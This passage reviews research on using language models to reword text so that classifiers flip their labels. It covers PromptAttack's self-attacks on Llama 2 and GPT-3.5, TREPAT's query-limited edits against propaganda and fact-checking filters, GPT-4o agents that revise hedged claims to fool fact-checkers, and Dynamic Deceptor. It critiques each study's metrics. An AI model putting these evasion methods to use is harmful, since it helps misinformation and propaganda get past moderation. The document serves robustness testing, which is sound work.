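The BERTScore thresholds lie between 0.92 and 0.94. The researchers set each one at the average score of that task's examples in AdvGLUE, the *Adversarial GLUE* set of Wang, Xu and colleagues. If the scores are spread evenly around that average, about half of AdvGLUE's examples would fail the filter. Xu and colleagues did not apply it to AdvGLUE, saying that the set's makers had already screened it carefully.

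A BERTScore threshold of 0.93 is less strict than it sounds, because near-gibberish can score only about 0.13 lower on a scale that nominally runs from 0 to 1. One of the low-scoring examples that Xu and colleagues print began as a headline about the rock band Phish holding its final concert in Vermont. A word-level attack changed it to "Rock band Pish clasp fial crnceot in green", which has a BERTScore of 0.80.

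The filter caught one failure of the five-example variant. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters copied the layout of the examples, returning the original sentence, an arrow and a second sentence. Given a review with the words "too much of the humor falls flat", it repeated them and added an arrow and the claim that too much of the humor "resonates deeply". With the filter, the examples lowered this model's average success rate from 50.82% to 40.08%. Without it, they barely changed the rate (71.73% against 72.63%).

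### Nine tries instead of one

The main results come from an ensemble attack. The model rewrites each text once under each of the nine instructions, and the researchers submit all nine versions to the victim classifier. The attack succeeds if at least one version passes the filter and changes the label, and the researchers keep the successful version with the highest BERTScore. Attacking one text this way takes nine rewriting requests and nine queries to the classifier.

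If the nine attempts failed independently of one another, a text would survive only if it survived each of them, so the ensemble's success rate would be

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{9}(1 - p_i)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the success rate of instruction *i* alone. For film reviews without examples, the rates range from 1.38% to 22.36%. The product is 0.9569 × 0.8224 × 0.9613 × 0.9862 × 0.9512 × 0.7831 × 0.7764 × 0.8959 × 0.8245, or about 0.32, which gives an expected rate of 68%. The reported rate is 56.00%. With five examples the same calculation gives 90%, against 75.23% reported.

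The shortfall means that the instructions tend to succeed on the same sentences. The overlap is only partial, because the ensemble of nine succeeds two and a half times as often on sentiment as the best single instruction, which reaches 22.36%. The relative gain is larger for duplicate questions, where no single instruction exceeds 12.50% and the ensemble reaches 37.03%.

Without examples in the prompt, PromptAttack's paraphrase and syntax instructions together can succeed on at most 21.32% of texts on average, the sum of their separate rates. The ensemble succeeded on 42.54%. So at least about half of its successes were on texts that neither kind of rewording flipped and that needed a typo, an added handle or a small word edit. With five examples, the share is at least a third. The two separate rates are therefore better evidence than the ensemble's rate of how often paraphrases defeat classifiers.

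Some of the gain may also be due to chance. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at its default settings, which leave some randomness in its answers, so a borderline label could change by chance in any of the nine submissions. Submitting the unaltered sentence nine times would measure how often the label changes without any rewording.

### Results on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

Xu and colleagues compared PromptAttack with two fixed sets of adversarial examples, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. Wang and colleagues made AdvGLUE by attacking versions of BERT and RoBERTa, small language models that they had trained on each GLUE task. They kept only examples that fooled all of those models, then had people check the labels. For AdvGLUE++, *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ran five word-level attacks on three open chat models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, and tested the GPT models on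 the resulting examples.

Each cell in the table gives average success rates over the six test sets, written as unfiltered → filtered. For AdvGLUE++, the only filter is the 15% word cap.

| Victim | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | PromptAttack ensemble | Ensemble with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 37.58% | 40.44% → 9.77% | 71.73% → 50.82% | 72.63% → 40.08% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 40.76% | 46.56% → 10.36% | 82.31% → 63.20% | 83.17% → 61.80% |
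| GPT-3.5 | 25.51% | 39.23% → 6.64% | 59.90% → 42.54% | 59.15% → 48.34% |

Xu and colleagues emphasize their comparison on GPT-3.5, where the five-example ensemble has a success rate of 48.34%, against 25.51% for AdvGLUE. Their highest rates for GPT-3.5 are on film-review sentiment, where the same attack succeeds on 75.23% of texts with the filter and 94.05% without it, while AdvGLUE succeeds on 33.04%. The researchers call rates without the filter meaningless because the examples may no longer mean what the originals did. That is a fair reason to prefer the 75.23% figure, but it is unclear how many of the successes that pass the filter have the same defect.

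Two of the defences they tried made the attack more successful. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step before it classified a review raised the attack's success rate from 76.98% to 85.74%, and using automatically optimised prompts raised it to 82.56%. A filter that blocks text with high perplexity lowered the attack's average success rate only from 48.34% to 47.72%, but lowered AdvGLUE's from 25.51% to 18.86%. This difference is consistent with Sultana and colleagues' finding, from work with perplexity detectors, that text from one language model does not have unusually high perplexity when another scores it.

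PromptAttack is also fast. Xu and colleagues estimate that it takes about two seconds per text through OpenAI's interface, compared with 50 seconds for AdvGLUE's methods and 330 for AdvGLUE++'s. The methods in both benchmarks also need substantial hardware. Testers who want a quick check on a new model have good reason to use PromptAttack, as long as they don't overinterpret the resulting rate.

### Whether 48% against 26% is a fair comparison

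AdvGLUE contains examples made to attack other models. A text that exploits a weakness in BERT may not fool GPT-3.5, so the set probably underestimates what an attacker who adapts to GPT-3.5 can achieve. Xu and colleagues make this point, and it is the best argument for the self-attack. But the gap between the two rates also has other causes.

AdvGLUE submits one finished example per text, while the PromptAttack ensemble submits nine. Used alone, none of the nine instructions beats AdvGLUE's average success rate of 25.51%, with or without examples, and the best reaches 16.99%. Wang and colleagues also preselected AdvGLUE's texts, keeping only those that had already succeeded against several models. Still, the advantage of attacking the right model appears only when the attacker can choose among nine versions.

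Wang and colleagues used both automatic filters and human annotators to build AdvGLUE. The filters, much like those in PromptAttack, capped word-level edits at 15% of words and ranked sentence-level edits by BERTScore. Examples also had to work against several models. Together, these steps removed 60% to 80% of the candidates. Of the rest, the researchers dropped 30% to 40% because too few of the five annotators agreed on a label, and another 20% to 30% because the annotators agreed on a different label from the original. On film-review sentiment, the whole process reduced the attacks' average success rate on their own target models from 63.48% to 6.47%.

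Annotators have not checked PromptAttack's successes as they did AdvGLUE's. If they rejected the same shares, between 30% and 56% would survive, and the success rate against GPT-3.5 would fall from 48.34% to roughly 15% to 27%. The fixed set's 25.51% is near the top of that range. This is only a rough estimate, because language-model edits may keep the label more often than the older attacks did, and because disagreement among annotators does not prove that a label changed. Having people who had not seen the originals classify a few hundred of the successes would show how many keep their label.

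The choice of filter matters even more for AdvGLUE++. *DecodingTrust* reports that the examples made against Alpaca fooled GPT-3.5 in 47.82% of cases and GPT-4 in 40.52%, averaged over tasks and attacks. Xu and colleagues tested the whole set on GPT-3.5 and measured a success rate of 39.23% without a filter and 6.64% with the 15% word cap. On RTE, the unfiltered AdvGLUE++ examples had a higher success rate than the unfiltered PromptAttack ensemble, 51.78% against 43.88%.

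*DecodingTrust* also shows that an attack can count as successful even when the model has not chosen a wrong label from the list. A language model classifies by writing text, which researchers then match to a label. Faced with adversarial texts, GPT-3.5 often replied that a sentence was jumbled or unclear, and GPT-4 sometimes answered "neutral" when the prompt offered only positive and negative. The usual formula counts any answer other than the correct label as a success for the attack. With one prompt, GPT-3.5 gave such off-list answers to 2.62% of ordinary texts and 9.82% of adversarial ones. These answers are too few to explain the large success rates, but their share is comparable to the entire success rate of a single PromptAttack instruction.

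### How much depends on the classification prompt

Unlike a small trained classifier's labels, a language model's labels depend on the prompt as well as the text, so Xu and colleagues averaged over four types of classification prompt. Two types only state the task, and two first give the model a role, such as a sentiment classifier. One type in each pair includes a few solved examples.

The type of prompt makes a modest difference for GPT-3.5, where the ensemble's success rate on sentiment lies between 54.71% and 57.27% for all four types. It matters much more for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. On QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the ensemble succeeds on 5.23% of texts with a plain prompt and 87.77% when the prompt includes solved examples. The published figure for the task, 45.62%, is an average that isn't representative of any of the four prompts. Testing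 only one type of prompt could therefore greatly overstate or understate the model's robustness.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the solved examples confuse the smaller model. Another possibility is that the low rate is misleading. If a classifier gives nearly every text the same label, it gets right mostly the texts that belong under that label, and rewording them rarely changes its answer. A model that answered "yes" to everything would be useless but have an attack success rate of 0%. Attack success rates should be reported with the victim model's original accuracy, preferably for each label separately.

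The researchers also conclude that prompts which assign a role always lower the success rate and might serve as a defence, but in their own results on sentiment, the ensemble's rate against the smaller Llama 2 rises from 62.00% to 73.16% when the prompt assigns a role. The tables also contain errors. For one of the MNLI sets, the four rates for GPT-3.5 under the five-example ensemble average 56.4%, but the printed average is 45.97%. The four rates are probably the unfiltered ones, whose average appears elsewhere as 56.42%.

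### What a self-attack shows about a model

If a rewording keeps the true label but changes the model's answer, the model has been inconsistent and its second answer is wrong. This is true of any successful adversarial example, whoever wrote it. Self-attacks are useful to developers because they find such cases without a second model or access to the victim's internal workings.

It doesn't follow that the model knows its own weaknesses. Xu and colleagues never ask it to predict how it will classify anything. It follows an editing instruction, and the researchers discover by trial which edits work. If self-knowledge played a part, a model's own examples should fool it more often than another model's would. The researchers tested this indirectly by submitting each model's nine versions of a text to other victims:

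| Model that wrote the examples | Success against Llama 2, 7 billion | Success against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion, no examples in the prompt | 50.82% | 38.15% |
| GPT-3.5, five examples in the prompt | 64.91% | 48.34% |

GPT-3.5 fooled Llama 2 more often than Llama 2 fooled itself. GPT-3.5's examples also fooled BERT classifiers trained for each task, with an average success rate of 36.89%. These results suggest that GPT-3.5 writes more effective adversarial examples than Llama 2 and that models share some weaknesses.

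The table also shows why self-attack rates are a poor way to rank models. By this measure, GPT-3.5 (48.34%) looks only slightly more robust than the smaller Llama 2 (50.82%). But when the same model rewrites the text for both, GPT-3.5 is clearly harder to fool, by 13 points when Llama 2 does the rewriting and 17 when GPT-3.5 does. GPT-3.5 is better at both classifying and attacking, and these advantages nearly cancel in a self-attack. A fair ranking would test every victim model against the same rewriter or set of rewriters.

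These transfer rates call for some caution because the two models that wrote the examples had different prompts, and because the attacker could again pick whichever of nine versions fooled the new victim, which is easier than transferring one finished example. In the table for the larger Llama 2, all seven rates for examples written by the smaller model also match, to two decimal places, the rates published for the larger model's attack on itself. One set of numbers probably duplicates the other, so the 63.20% reported for the larger model's self-attack may actually be the rate for the smaller model's examples.

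A low self-attack success rate is ambiguous for the same reason. The classifier may be robust, or the rewriter may be bad at rewording, refuse the request or barely change the text.

A model that attacks itself can also make related mistakes in both roles. Suppose it misses the sarcasm in a negative review and takes it for praise. It may then rewrite the review as actual praise and correctly classify the new version as positive. The test records a classification error because the original label was negative, but the mistake happened during the rewriting. Replacing the ski-mask joke with financial advice is the sort of change such a misreading would produce. A separate rewriter can also misread a text, but it is less likely to misread it in the same way as the victim.

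### A related experiment in reading comprehension

In *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could mislead itself when answering questions about a passage. They had GPT-4 edit passages in ways known to mislead question-answering systems. It added a distractor, a sentence that answers a similar question with one major difference, at the start or end of the passage. It also inserted words between the correct answer and nearby words from the question, and reworded the text around the answer to share fewer words with the question. At most steps GPT-4 produced several versions, and the researchers kept the one that made GPT-3.5 most confidently wrong.

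The researchers then read the 600 edited passages and discarded those in which the edit had changed the correct answer, leaving 490. They scored answers by F1, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. On passages from SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, GPT-4's score fell from 87.4 to 69.8. On news articles it fell from 65.6 to 54.4. The score of GPT-3.5, whose confidence had guided the edits, fell much further on SQuAD, from 80.5 to 44.0.

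Levy and colleagues also ran a control in which GPT-4 lengthened the SQuAD passages and rephrased the sentence with the answer without trying to mislead, and its own score fell to 79.2. Ordinary editing therefore accounts for 8.2 of the 17.6 points lost, and deliberate targeting for the other 9.4. PromptAttack has no comparable figure for paraphrases written without asking for a different label, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from that request.

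This experiment is only partly a test of a model attacking itself by rewording. GPT-3.5 in effect chose the edits, so GPT-4's errors reflect transfer between models as much as vulnerability to its own edits, and a planted distractor adds a new claim to the passage. The researchers repeated the test with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which spoiled only 5.5% of the passages, compared with 18.3% before. Its own score on SQuAD still fell from 74.6 to 55.8. The researchers infer that models are unlikely to become less vulnerable to their own edits as they improve, but two versions of one model, released three months apart, are weak evidence for that prediction.

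## Simulated attacks on separate classifiers with a limited number of queries

Most content filters can only assign labels, so they cannot write attacks on themselves. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion designed TREPAT to attack such filters and presented it in 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. One model rewords the text to fool a separately trained classifier. The attacker may test only a limited number of versions on the classifier, and this limit largely determines which methods work.

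### From one rewording to many small edits

TREPAT first cuts the text into fragments at line breaks and the ends of sentences, then divides long sentences at punctuation marks such as commas and colons, as long as each piece has at least 60 characters. The researchers had noticed that small language models often leave out important parts when they reword a long sentence whole. Fragments under 60 characters also lost meaning, because they gave the model too little context.

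A language model then writes several rewordings of each fragment. The researchers compared six prompts: rephrase, paraphrase, simplify, make the text more formal, make it less formal, and make changes while trying to keep the meaning. The last only asks the model to try to keep the meaning, and in early trials it led to bolder edits. None of the prompts mentions the victim classifier or its labels. Unlike PromptAttack's prompts, TREPAT's therefore don't give the model that reason to change what the text says, though it can still get the meaning wrong.

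Next, TREPAT breaks each rewording into small edits. In the researchers' example, the original sentence is "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." The model returned "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." An algorithm compares the two word by word and finds three edits:

- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
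- "discontent" becomes "unease"

The three edits can be applied in any combination, which gives seven altered versions of the sentence. Thirty edits would give more than a billion (2³⁰ − 1), so TREPAT uses beam search, which extends only the most promising candidates at each step.

Suppose a victim assigns the food-price sentence to a class with probability 0.90. TREPAT first tests each edit alone, and the probability falls to 0.84 with "surge in", 0.88 with "has caused" and 0.70 with "unease". It then tries the edits in pairs, and "surge in" with "unease" lowers the probability to 0.58. All three together lower it to 0.47, below the threshold of 0.5, so the label changes. In a longer text TREPAT can't try every combination, so at each step it keeps the five versions that have lowered the probability most. If it runs out of edits before the label changes, it has the model reword the best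 version so far and continues from there. This search needs score feedback because the label stays the same until the last step.

TREPAT discards edits that only insert or only delete words, because these often result from the model moving text within the fragment. The rule also blocks the simplest way to reverse a claim, which is to insert "not". TREPAT also discards any edit that changes more than two-thirds of a fragment or one-third of the whole text.

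### The tasks, the victims and the BODEGA score

The researchers tested TREPAT on the four tasks of the BODEGA benchmark, each with about 400 texts to attack:

- *Propaganda:* does a sentence from a news article contain a propaganda technique?
- *Fact-checking:* does the evidence from Wikipedia support a claim or refute it?
- *Rumours:* does a Twitter thread start from a rumour?
- *Hyperpartisan news:* does an article come from a strongly partisan outlet?

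For each task, the attacks targeted four classifiers: a small recurrent network trained from scratch, BERT, and the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma model. In each of the 16 combinations of task and classifier, the attacker had 50 queries per text.

In preliminary runs, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion compared six open language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters as rewriters. No model did best on every task, and the smallest had the highest score on both rumours and news. They chose OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, for its openness. Of the six requests they compared, informal rewording scored best on news and encyclopaedic text and formal rewording scored best on tweets, so in each case the best request was for a style unlike the original's.

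The BODEGA score of a single rewording multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{BODEGA}(x, x') = \mathbb{1}[f(x') \neq f(x)] \cdot \text{sem}(x, x') \cdot \text{char}(x, x')$$

The first is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 otherwise, and the other two are the BLEURT and character scores described earlier. An attack's score is the average over all texts in the set, including those on which it failed.

If "surge in" alone had changed the classifier's verdict on the food-price sentence, the character similarity would be 0.91 and, with a semantic score of 0.90, the BODEGA score would be 0.82. A complete paraphrase with the same semantic score but a character similarity of 0.50 would get 0.45. The BODEGA score therefore favours small edits even when a larger rewording is equally faithful.

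The first factor counts every changed verdict, including those that correct a classifier's mistake, so the share of changed verdicts differs from the attack success rate as this field usually defines it. The difference hardly matters for BERT on fact-checking, where its F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) is 0.94. On propaganda, its F-score is only 0.64. If its precision and recall were equal, it would have mislabelled about a fifth of the sentences before any attack.

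### Whole rewordings against selected edits

The researchers tested two versions of TREPAT, one that submits the model's rewordings whole and one that searches through the individual edits. They compared both with three word-substitution attacks: BERT-ATTACK, a modified BERT-ATTACK that chooses words at random, and BeamAttack, from a team in the InCrediblAE competition.

The better of the two TREPAT versions had the highest BODEGA score in 15 of the 16 settings, counting a tie with BERT-ATTACK on propaganda with BERT as the victim. The exception was propaganda with the larger Gemma as the victim. Each version on its own beat all three competitors in 12 settings. The version that uses whole rewordings lost in every propaganda setting, and the version that uses selected edits tied or lost in some propaganda and news settings.

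The results for fact-checking with BERT as the victim show how the two versions differ:

| Attack | Verdicts changed | Semantic score | Character score | BODEGA score | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAT, whole rewordings | 64% | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 25 |
| TREPAT, selected edits | 44% | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 34 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 31% | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 47 |
| BeamAttack | 10% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 49 |

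A whole rewording makes all its edits at once, including those that do nothing to change the classifier's decision. The search adds edits gradually and stops as soon as the decision changes, so it keeps more of the original text. But it needs more queries and more often runs out of them before it succeeds.

Which version is the better attack depends on how many of its successes readers would judge to have kept the original meaning. Whole rewordings changed the verdict on 261 of the 405 texts, and selected edits on 180. Whole rewordings would therefore still produce more genuine adversarial examples if the share of their successes that kept the meaning was at least 69% (180/261) of the share for selected edits. Nobody has measured those shares, and the semantic scores can't replace them because BLEURT agreed poorly with people in the InCrediblAE evaluation.

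The propaganda results show that the share of changed verdicts can be misleading by itself. Rewording whole texts changed 75% of the larger Gemma's verdicts, but the semantic score was only 0.41. Selected edits changed 39%, but their semantic score was 0.72 and their BODEGA score was higher (0.24 compared with 0.16).

Which victim model looks most robust also depends on the attack. In the original BODEGA experiments, which used word and character changes and older paraphrasing methods with no query limit, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion found that Gemma was often easier to fool than BERT. On fact-checking, the best attack scored 0.58 against the larger Gemma and 0.53 against BERT, but TREPAT scored 0.30 against Gemma and 0.38 against BERT. On propaganda and rumours, Gemma is still the easier target for TREPAT.

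### Text length and the query budget

The two BODEGA studies used the same tasks and the same four kinds of victim, so they show what a limit of 50 queries does to the same attack. The table gives the share of verdicts changed, averaged over the four victims:

| Task | Average length in words | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | Queries it used on average | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | TREPAT selected edits, 50 queries | TREPAT whole rewordings, 50 queries |
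|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 72% | 76 | 40% | 45% | 70% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 83% | 153 | 32% | 42% | 64% |
| Rumours | 320 | 62% | 860 | 6% | 18% | 22% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 90% | 910 | 0% | 17% | 30% |

With no limit on queries, BERT-ATTACK does best on news articles, but with 50 queries it never succeeds on them. This is because it first removes words one at a time and queries the victim classifier after each removal to find out which words matter. In a 709-word article, it uses up all 50 queries before it replaces anything. The version that chooses words at random skips this step and changed 11% to 28% of the verdicts on news, depending on the victim.

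Length affects TREPAT less, because a single query can test a reworded fragment with several changed words, but TREPAT still does worse on long texts. Rumour threads are particularly difficult, perhaps because each post gives the classifier some evidence, so an attacker has to change many posts.

A high semantic score also means less for a long text, because the score is averaged over sentences, which dilutes any change. TREPAT's selected edits scored 0.94 on news against BERT and 0.82 on fact-checking, but a news article has far more sentences than a claim with its evidence.

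Przybyła, McGill and Saggion repeated the comparison with limits of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries. Both versions of TREPAT clearly outperformed the word-substitution attacks at limits from 10 to 100, and BeamAttack showed its advantage only at 250. They acknowledge that they did not fully adapt BeamAttack to a small number of queries and that it could probably do better. The limit counts only queries to the classifier under attack, so the attacker can generate any number of rewordings. This is realistic for someone who runs a small open model on their own computer, but it means that a 50-query attack takes more computation with TREPAT than with a simple word-swapping program.

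### What two linguists preferred

Two linguists compared TREPAT's output with that of the best word-substitution attack in each setting, without knowing which was which. They judged 350 cases: 165 from propaganda, 100 from fact-checking, 41 from rumours and 44 from news. The percentages below exclude cases where they had no preference.

| Task | Preferred TREPAT for meaning | Preferred TREPAT for naturalness |
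|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 64% | 53% |
| Fact-checking | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 69% | 52% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 75% | 59% |

When both linguists judged a case and made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time about meaning and 63% about naturalness. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time. The preference for TREPAT on meaning is therefore reasonably well supported, but most of the naturalness results are hard to distinguish from no preference. For example, the 59% for news matches 19 choices out of 32.

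One propaganda example shows how TREPAT preserved meaning better than BERT-ATTACK. In the original sentence, the Guardian newspaper had "rowed back" its certainty that a story rested on "verified facts". TREPAT changed the last phrase to "confirmed data" and replaced "rowed back" with a slightly clumsy substitute. BERT-ATTACK changed only one word, but it replaced "Guardian" with "forward", which removed the newspaper's name.

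On fact-checking, TREPAT often repeated itself, which probably explains its poor result for naturalness. In one case, the claim was that the American footballer Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers, and the evidence said that the team had selected him in the 2011 draft. TREPAT's version says twice that "the 2011 NFL draft" selected him and no longer names the team in the evidence. The researchers present this as an example of unnatural repetition, but leaving out the team also changes the meaning, so a classifier that changes its verdict is arguably right.

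The linguists compared only cases in which both attacks had succeeded. These are presumably the easier texts, on which a small edit is enough. The linguists did not see the cases in which only TREPAT succeeded, which are the main reason for its higher scores and probably include those that took the most rewording.

### Whether informal propaganda is still propaganda

For propaganda, TREPAT used the request for informal rewording. The dataset's annotators marked propaganda by its rhetorical techniques, including appeals to emotion, and informal writing tends to be more emotional. Rewording a text this way can therefore change its correct label without changing its factual content.

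The risk that rewording changes the correct label depends on the original label. When a classifier correctly flags a sentence as propaganda, an informal version will usually keep the propaganda technique or make it stronger. If the classifier then misses the reworded sentence, it has made a real error. The main exception is that language models tend to replace crude phrases with euphemisms, which may remove the technique.

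The annotators found no propaganda in about 71% of the sentences in the dataset. Rewording such a sentence informally can add a propaganda technique. In one of TREPAT's outputs, "know nothing at all about Catholicism" became "don't have a clue about Catholicism", and the researchers also found phrases such as "right in the gut". If the classifier then labels the reworded sentence as propaganda, it may be correct, but the BODEGA score counts a change of label in either direction as a success.

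The human evaluation doesn't settle this. The linguists were told in the guidelines not to assess credibility, on the grounds that experts had already done so, but the experts had labelled only the original sentences.

In their earlier work on word substitutions, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion did check whether the labels still applied. They took the 20 highest-scoring examples from each task, all made by BERT-ATTACK against the recurrent network, and looked for changes large enough that the original label might no longer hold. They found none in propaganda, one in news, five in fact-checking (25%) and eight in rumours (40%). The propaganda result is reassuring for single-word swaps, half of which were plain synonyms, but it may not apply to changes in the style of a whole sentence. Because these were the highest-scoring examples, the rates for fact-checking and rumours are probably higher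 among ordinary successful attacks.

Annotators could label the rewritten sentences with the same 14 techniques, without seeing the originals, to check how many of the original labels still apply. Reporting the results separately for sentences that started as propaganda would also help, because those are the ones a propagandist would want to get past a filter.

### Ten queries and a yes-or-no answer

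TREPAT needs the victim's probability scores, which an outsider normally can't see. In an April 2026 study, Bethany and colleagues withheld these scores and allowed only ten queries per text. They attacked fact-checking pipelines, which search for evidence about a claim and then decide whether the evidence supports it. Such a system can fail at more than one point. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a 2026 survey, notes that multi-step detectors are open to attack through their planning, retrieval, tools and memory as well as through the input text.

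The attack uses two agents, both running OpenAI's GPT-4o. One rewrites the claim. If the attempt fails, the other reads the history of attempts and revises the instructions for the next one. For example, if a rewrite strayed too far from the original, the new instructions require a closer match. The researchers started with 500 political statements that the fact-checking website PolitiFact had rated, and simplified its six ratings to true and false.

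A rewrite counts as a success only if it changes the pipeline's answer to the wrong one and passes four checks:

1. The cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings must be at least 0.61.
2. The BERTScore, rescaled so that unrelated sentences score close to 0, must be at least 0.77.
3. GPT-4o must answer that the core assertion is unchanged.
4. A smaller version of GPT-4o must judge the text grammatical and readable.

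An earlier version of the study, *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025), reports the same success rates and states that they cover only claims the pipeline initially classified correctly.

| Pipeline | Source of evidence | Accuracy on the original claims | Best word-level attack | Rewriter with fixed instructions | Rewriter with revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | Google Search | 82.4% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% |
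| ICL | Google Search | 71.2% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% |
| Perplexity | live web search | 86.2% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% |
| ClaimBuster | keyword matching | 61.0% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% |

Verifact and ICL are research systems that Bethany and colleagues rebuilt with language models from 2024. Perplexity is a commercial service, and ClaimBuster is an older public fact-checking tool. ClaimBuster often replied that it lacked enough information, and its 97% counts these replies as wrong answers, even though declining to judge a strangely worded claim is not the same as accepting it as true. Bethany and colleagues treat ClaimBuster as a reference point and focus on the range of 19.95% to 40.34% for the modern systems.

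The comparison with word-level attacks, which reached at most 3.90% on those systems, is uneven. The four older attacks need probability scores, so the researchers trained a substitute classifier and had the attacks search it for weaknesses, while the rewriter tested its versions on the real pipeline. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the rewriter with fixed instructions isolates the benefit of rewording whole sentences. It doesn't, because it also gets up to ten answers from the real pipeline. It instead isolates the benefit of revising the instructions, which is between 4 and 10 percentage points on the modern systems. To measure the benefit of rewording, the researchers would have to let a word-swapping program try ten versions directly on the same pipeline.

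The attack reached 60% to 75% of its final success rate within four attempts. The experiments stopped at ten attempts, and the two versions of the study differ in their extrapolations beyond that. *CAMOUFLAGE* suggests that the rate could rise further, while the 2026 paper predicts a gain of less than two points.

The researchers also suggest that more accurate pipelines are harder to fool. Perplexity and ClaimBuster fit this pattern, but the attack succeeded more often on Verifact than on ICL, even though Verifact is more accurate. Four systems are too few to establish the relationship.

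### Whether the rewritten claims were still the same claims

Successful rewrites used "might", "some", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals did. They were also 28% to 54% longer and considerably harder to read. The researchers describe these changes as stylistic, but hedging can change whether a claim is true. In a hypothetical case where a new law only sets efficiency standards, "The new law bans gas stoves" is false, but "The new law could potentially restrict some gas stoves" may well be true. If it is, a pipeline that accepts it has not made a mistake. Embedding checks may pass the rewrite because the two sentences share a subject and many words, and GPT-4o could reasonably decide either way on whether it keeps the core assertion.

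Three graduate students judged 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, and the researchers used their judgments to set the two similarity thresholds. With those thresholds and the GPT-4o checks, the system accepted no pair that the students had rejected, though it rejected many that they had accepted. *CAMOUFLAGE* therefore states that human evaluation validated the rewrites. The 2026 paper, however, acknowledges that people never judged the successful rewrites.

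This gap matters for three reasons. First, the researchers chose the thresholds on the same 200 pairs that they used to count the errors, which made a count of zero more likely. Second, the number of accepted pairs limits what we can conclude from a count of zero. If the checks had accepted 50 of the 200 pairs, finding no errors among them would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Third, the attack keeps revising its text until something passes the checks and changes the pipeline's answer, so the successes will include more of the checks' mistakes than an ordinary sample would. The students also disagreed fairly often about meaning, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, which is interpreted on the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Their guidelines allowed for differences in wording, style and level of detail, so they may have accepted some of the hedged claims.

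The researchers' defence gives only ambiguous evidence on whether the hedges in the rewrites changed the claims' meaning. They had GPT-4o simplify each successful rewrite before the pipeline saw it, with instructions to keep the exact meaning and remove ambiguous qualifiers. The success rate fell from 40.34% to 20.77% on Verifact, from 30.35% to 10.57% on ICL and from 19.95% to 10.43% on Perplexity. The defence may have removed hedges that only distracted the pipeline, or it may have restored false claims that the hedges had changed, which the pipeline then correctly rejected. Either would explain the drop. Bethany and colleagues don't report how simplification affects ordinary claims, some of which include a "might" for good reason, and they did not let the attacker adapt to the defence.

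### What simulation leaves out

Most of the classifiers attacked in these studies are models that researchers trained or assembled themselves. Perplexity and ClaimBuster are real services, but they check claims on request and do not moderate posts. A social media platform may use its classifier only as a first filter before a person looks at the post, and it may replace the model often to keep up with new topics. The platform can also consider who is posting. A rewording that changes a classifier's verdict in the laboratory may therefore not affect whether the post stays online.

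The query budgets are guesses too. The TREPAT experiments rely on a range of 10 to 100 posts a day, which is how much an ordinary user may post. A platform would probably notice an account submitting versions of the same rejected article well before the fiftieth. BODEGA also lets the attacker edit the whole input, including the Wikipedia evidence in fact-checking and other people's replies in rumour detection. An attacker on a real platform would usually control only the claim or the first post.

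Other simplifications may make the simulated attackers weaker than real ones. TREPAT treats each text separately, but a persistent attacker could learn from earlier attempts which kinds of wording fool the classifier. If a platform uses a publicly available model, the attacker could also run a copy and query it without limit. Neither study measures how common such attackers are or how successful they would be.

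Przybyła, McGill and Saggion considered testing a live platform but rejected the idea. They point out that it would be illegal in most countries and break the platforms' terms of service. A successful test would also publish the misinformation that the filter is meant to stop.

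## Experiments in which a language model also judges the meaning

Bethany and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a rewritten claim still made the same assertion, and also required the claim to pass two similarity formulas. Sultana and colleagues (Findings of EMNLP, November 2025) relied only on a language model's judgment. In their main experiments, a single model, either GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B, wrote the rewordings, classified them and decided whether they kept the meaning. Its success rates reached 100% on some tasks. The researchers also read some of the successful texts and described what was wrong with them, which shows how a judge's errors can affect the success rate.

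### How the two attacks work

The more elaborate attack, Dynamic Deceptor, starts from a text that the victim has classified correctly, such as a spam message labelled as spam. It gives the same model five roles through five different prompts:

1. An explainer states why the text might have received its label. For a spam message, it might point to phrases such as "free offer".
2. A planner turns the explanation into instructions for rewording that particular text.
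3. A rewriter follows the instructions.
4. The victim classifies the new version.
5. A judge scores the similarity of the new version to the original from 1 to 10.

The attack succeeds if the label has changed and the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise the explainer comments on the failed version, and the planner uses that comment and the score to revise its instructions for the next round. The attack fails if it has not succeeded after eight rounds. The explainer sees only the text and its label, so its explanation is a plausible guess at why the victim classifier chose that label.

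Static Deceptor omits the explainer and the planner. The rewriter gets the same general instructions for every text and must choose what to change on its own. After a failure, the only feedback it gets is whether the label changed and whether the score was high enough.

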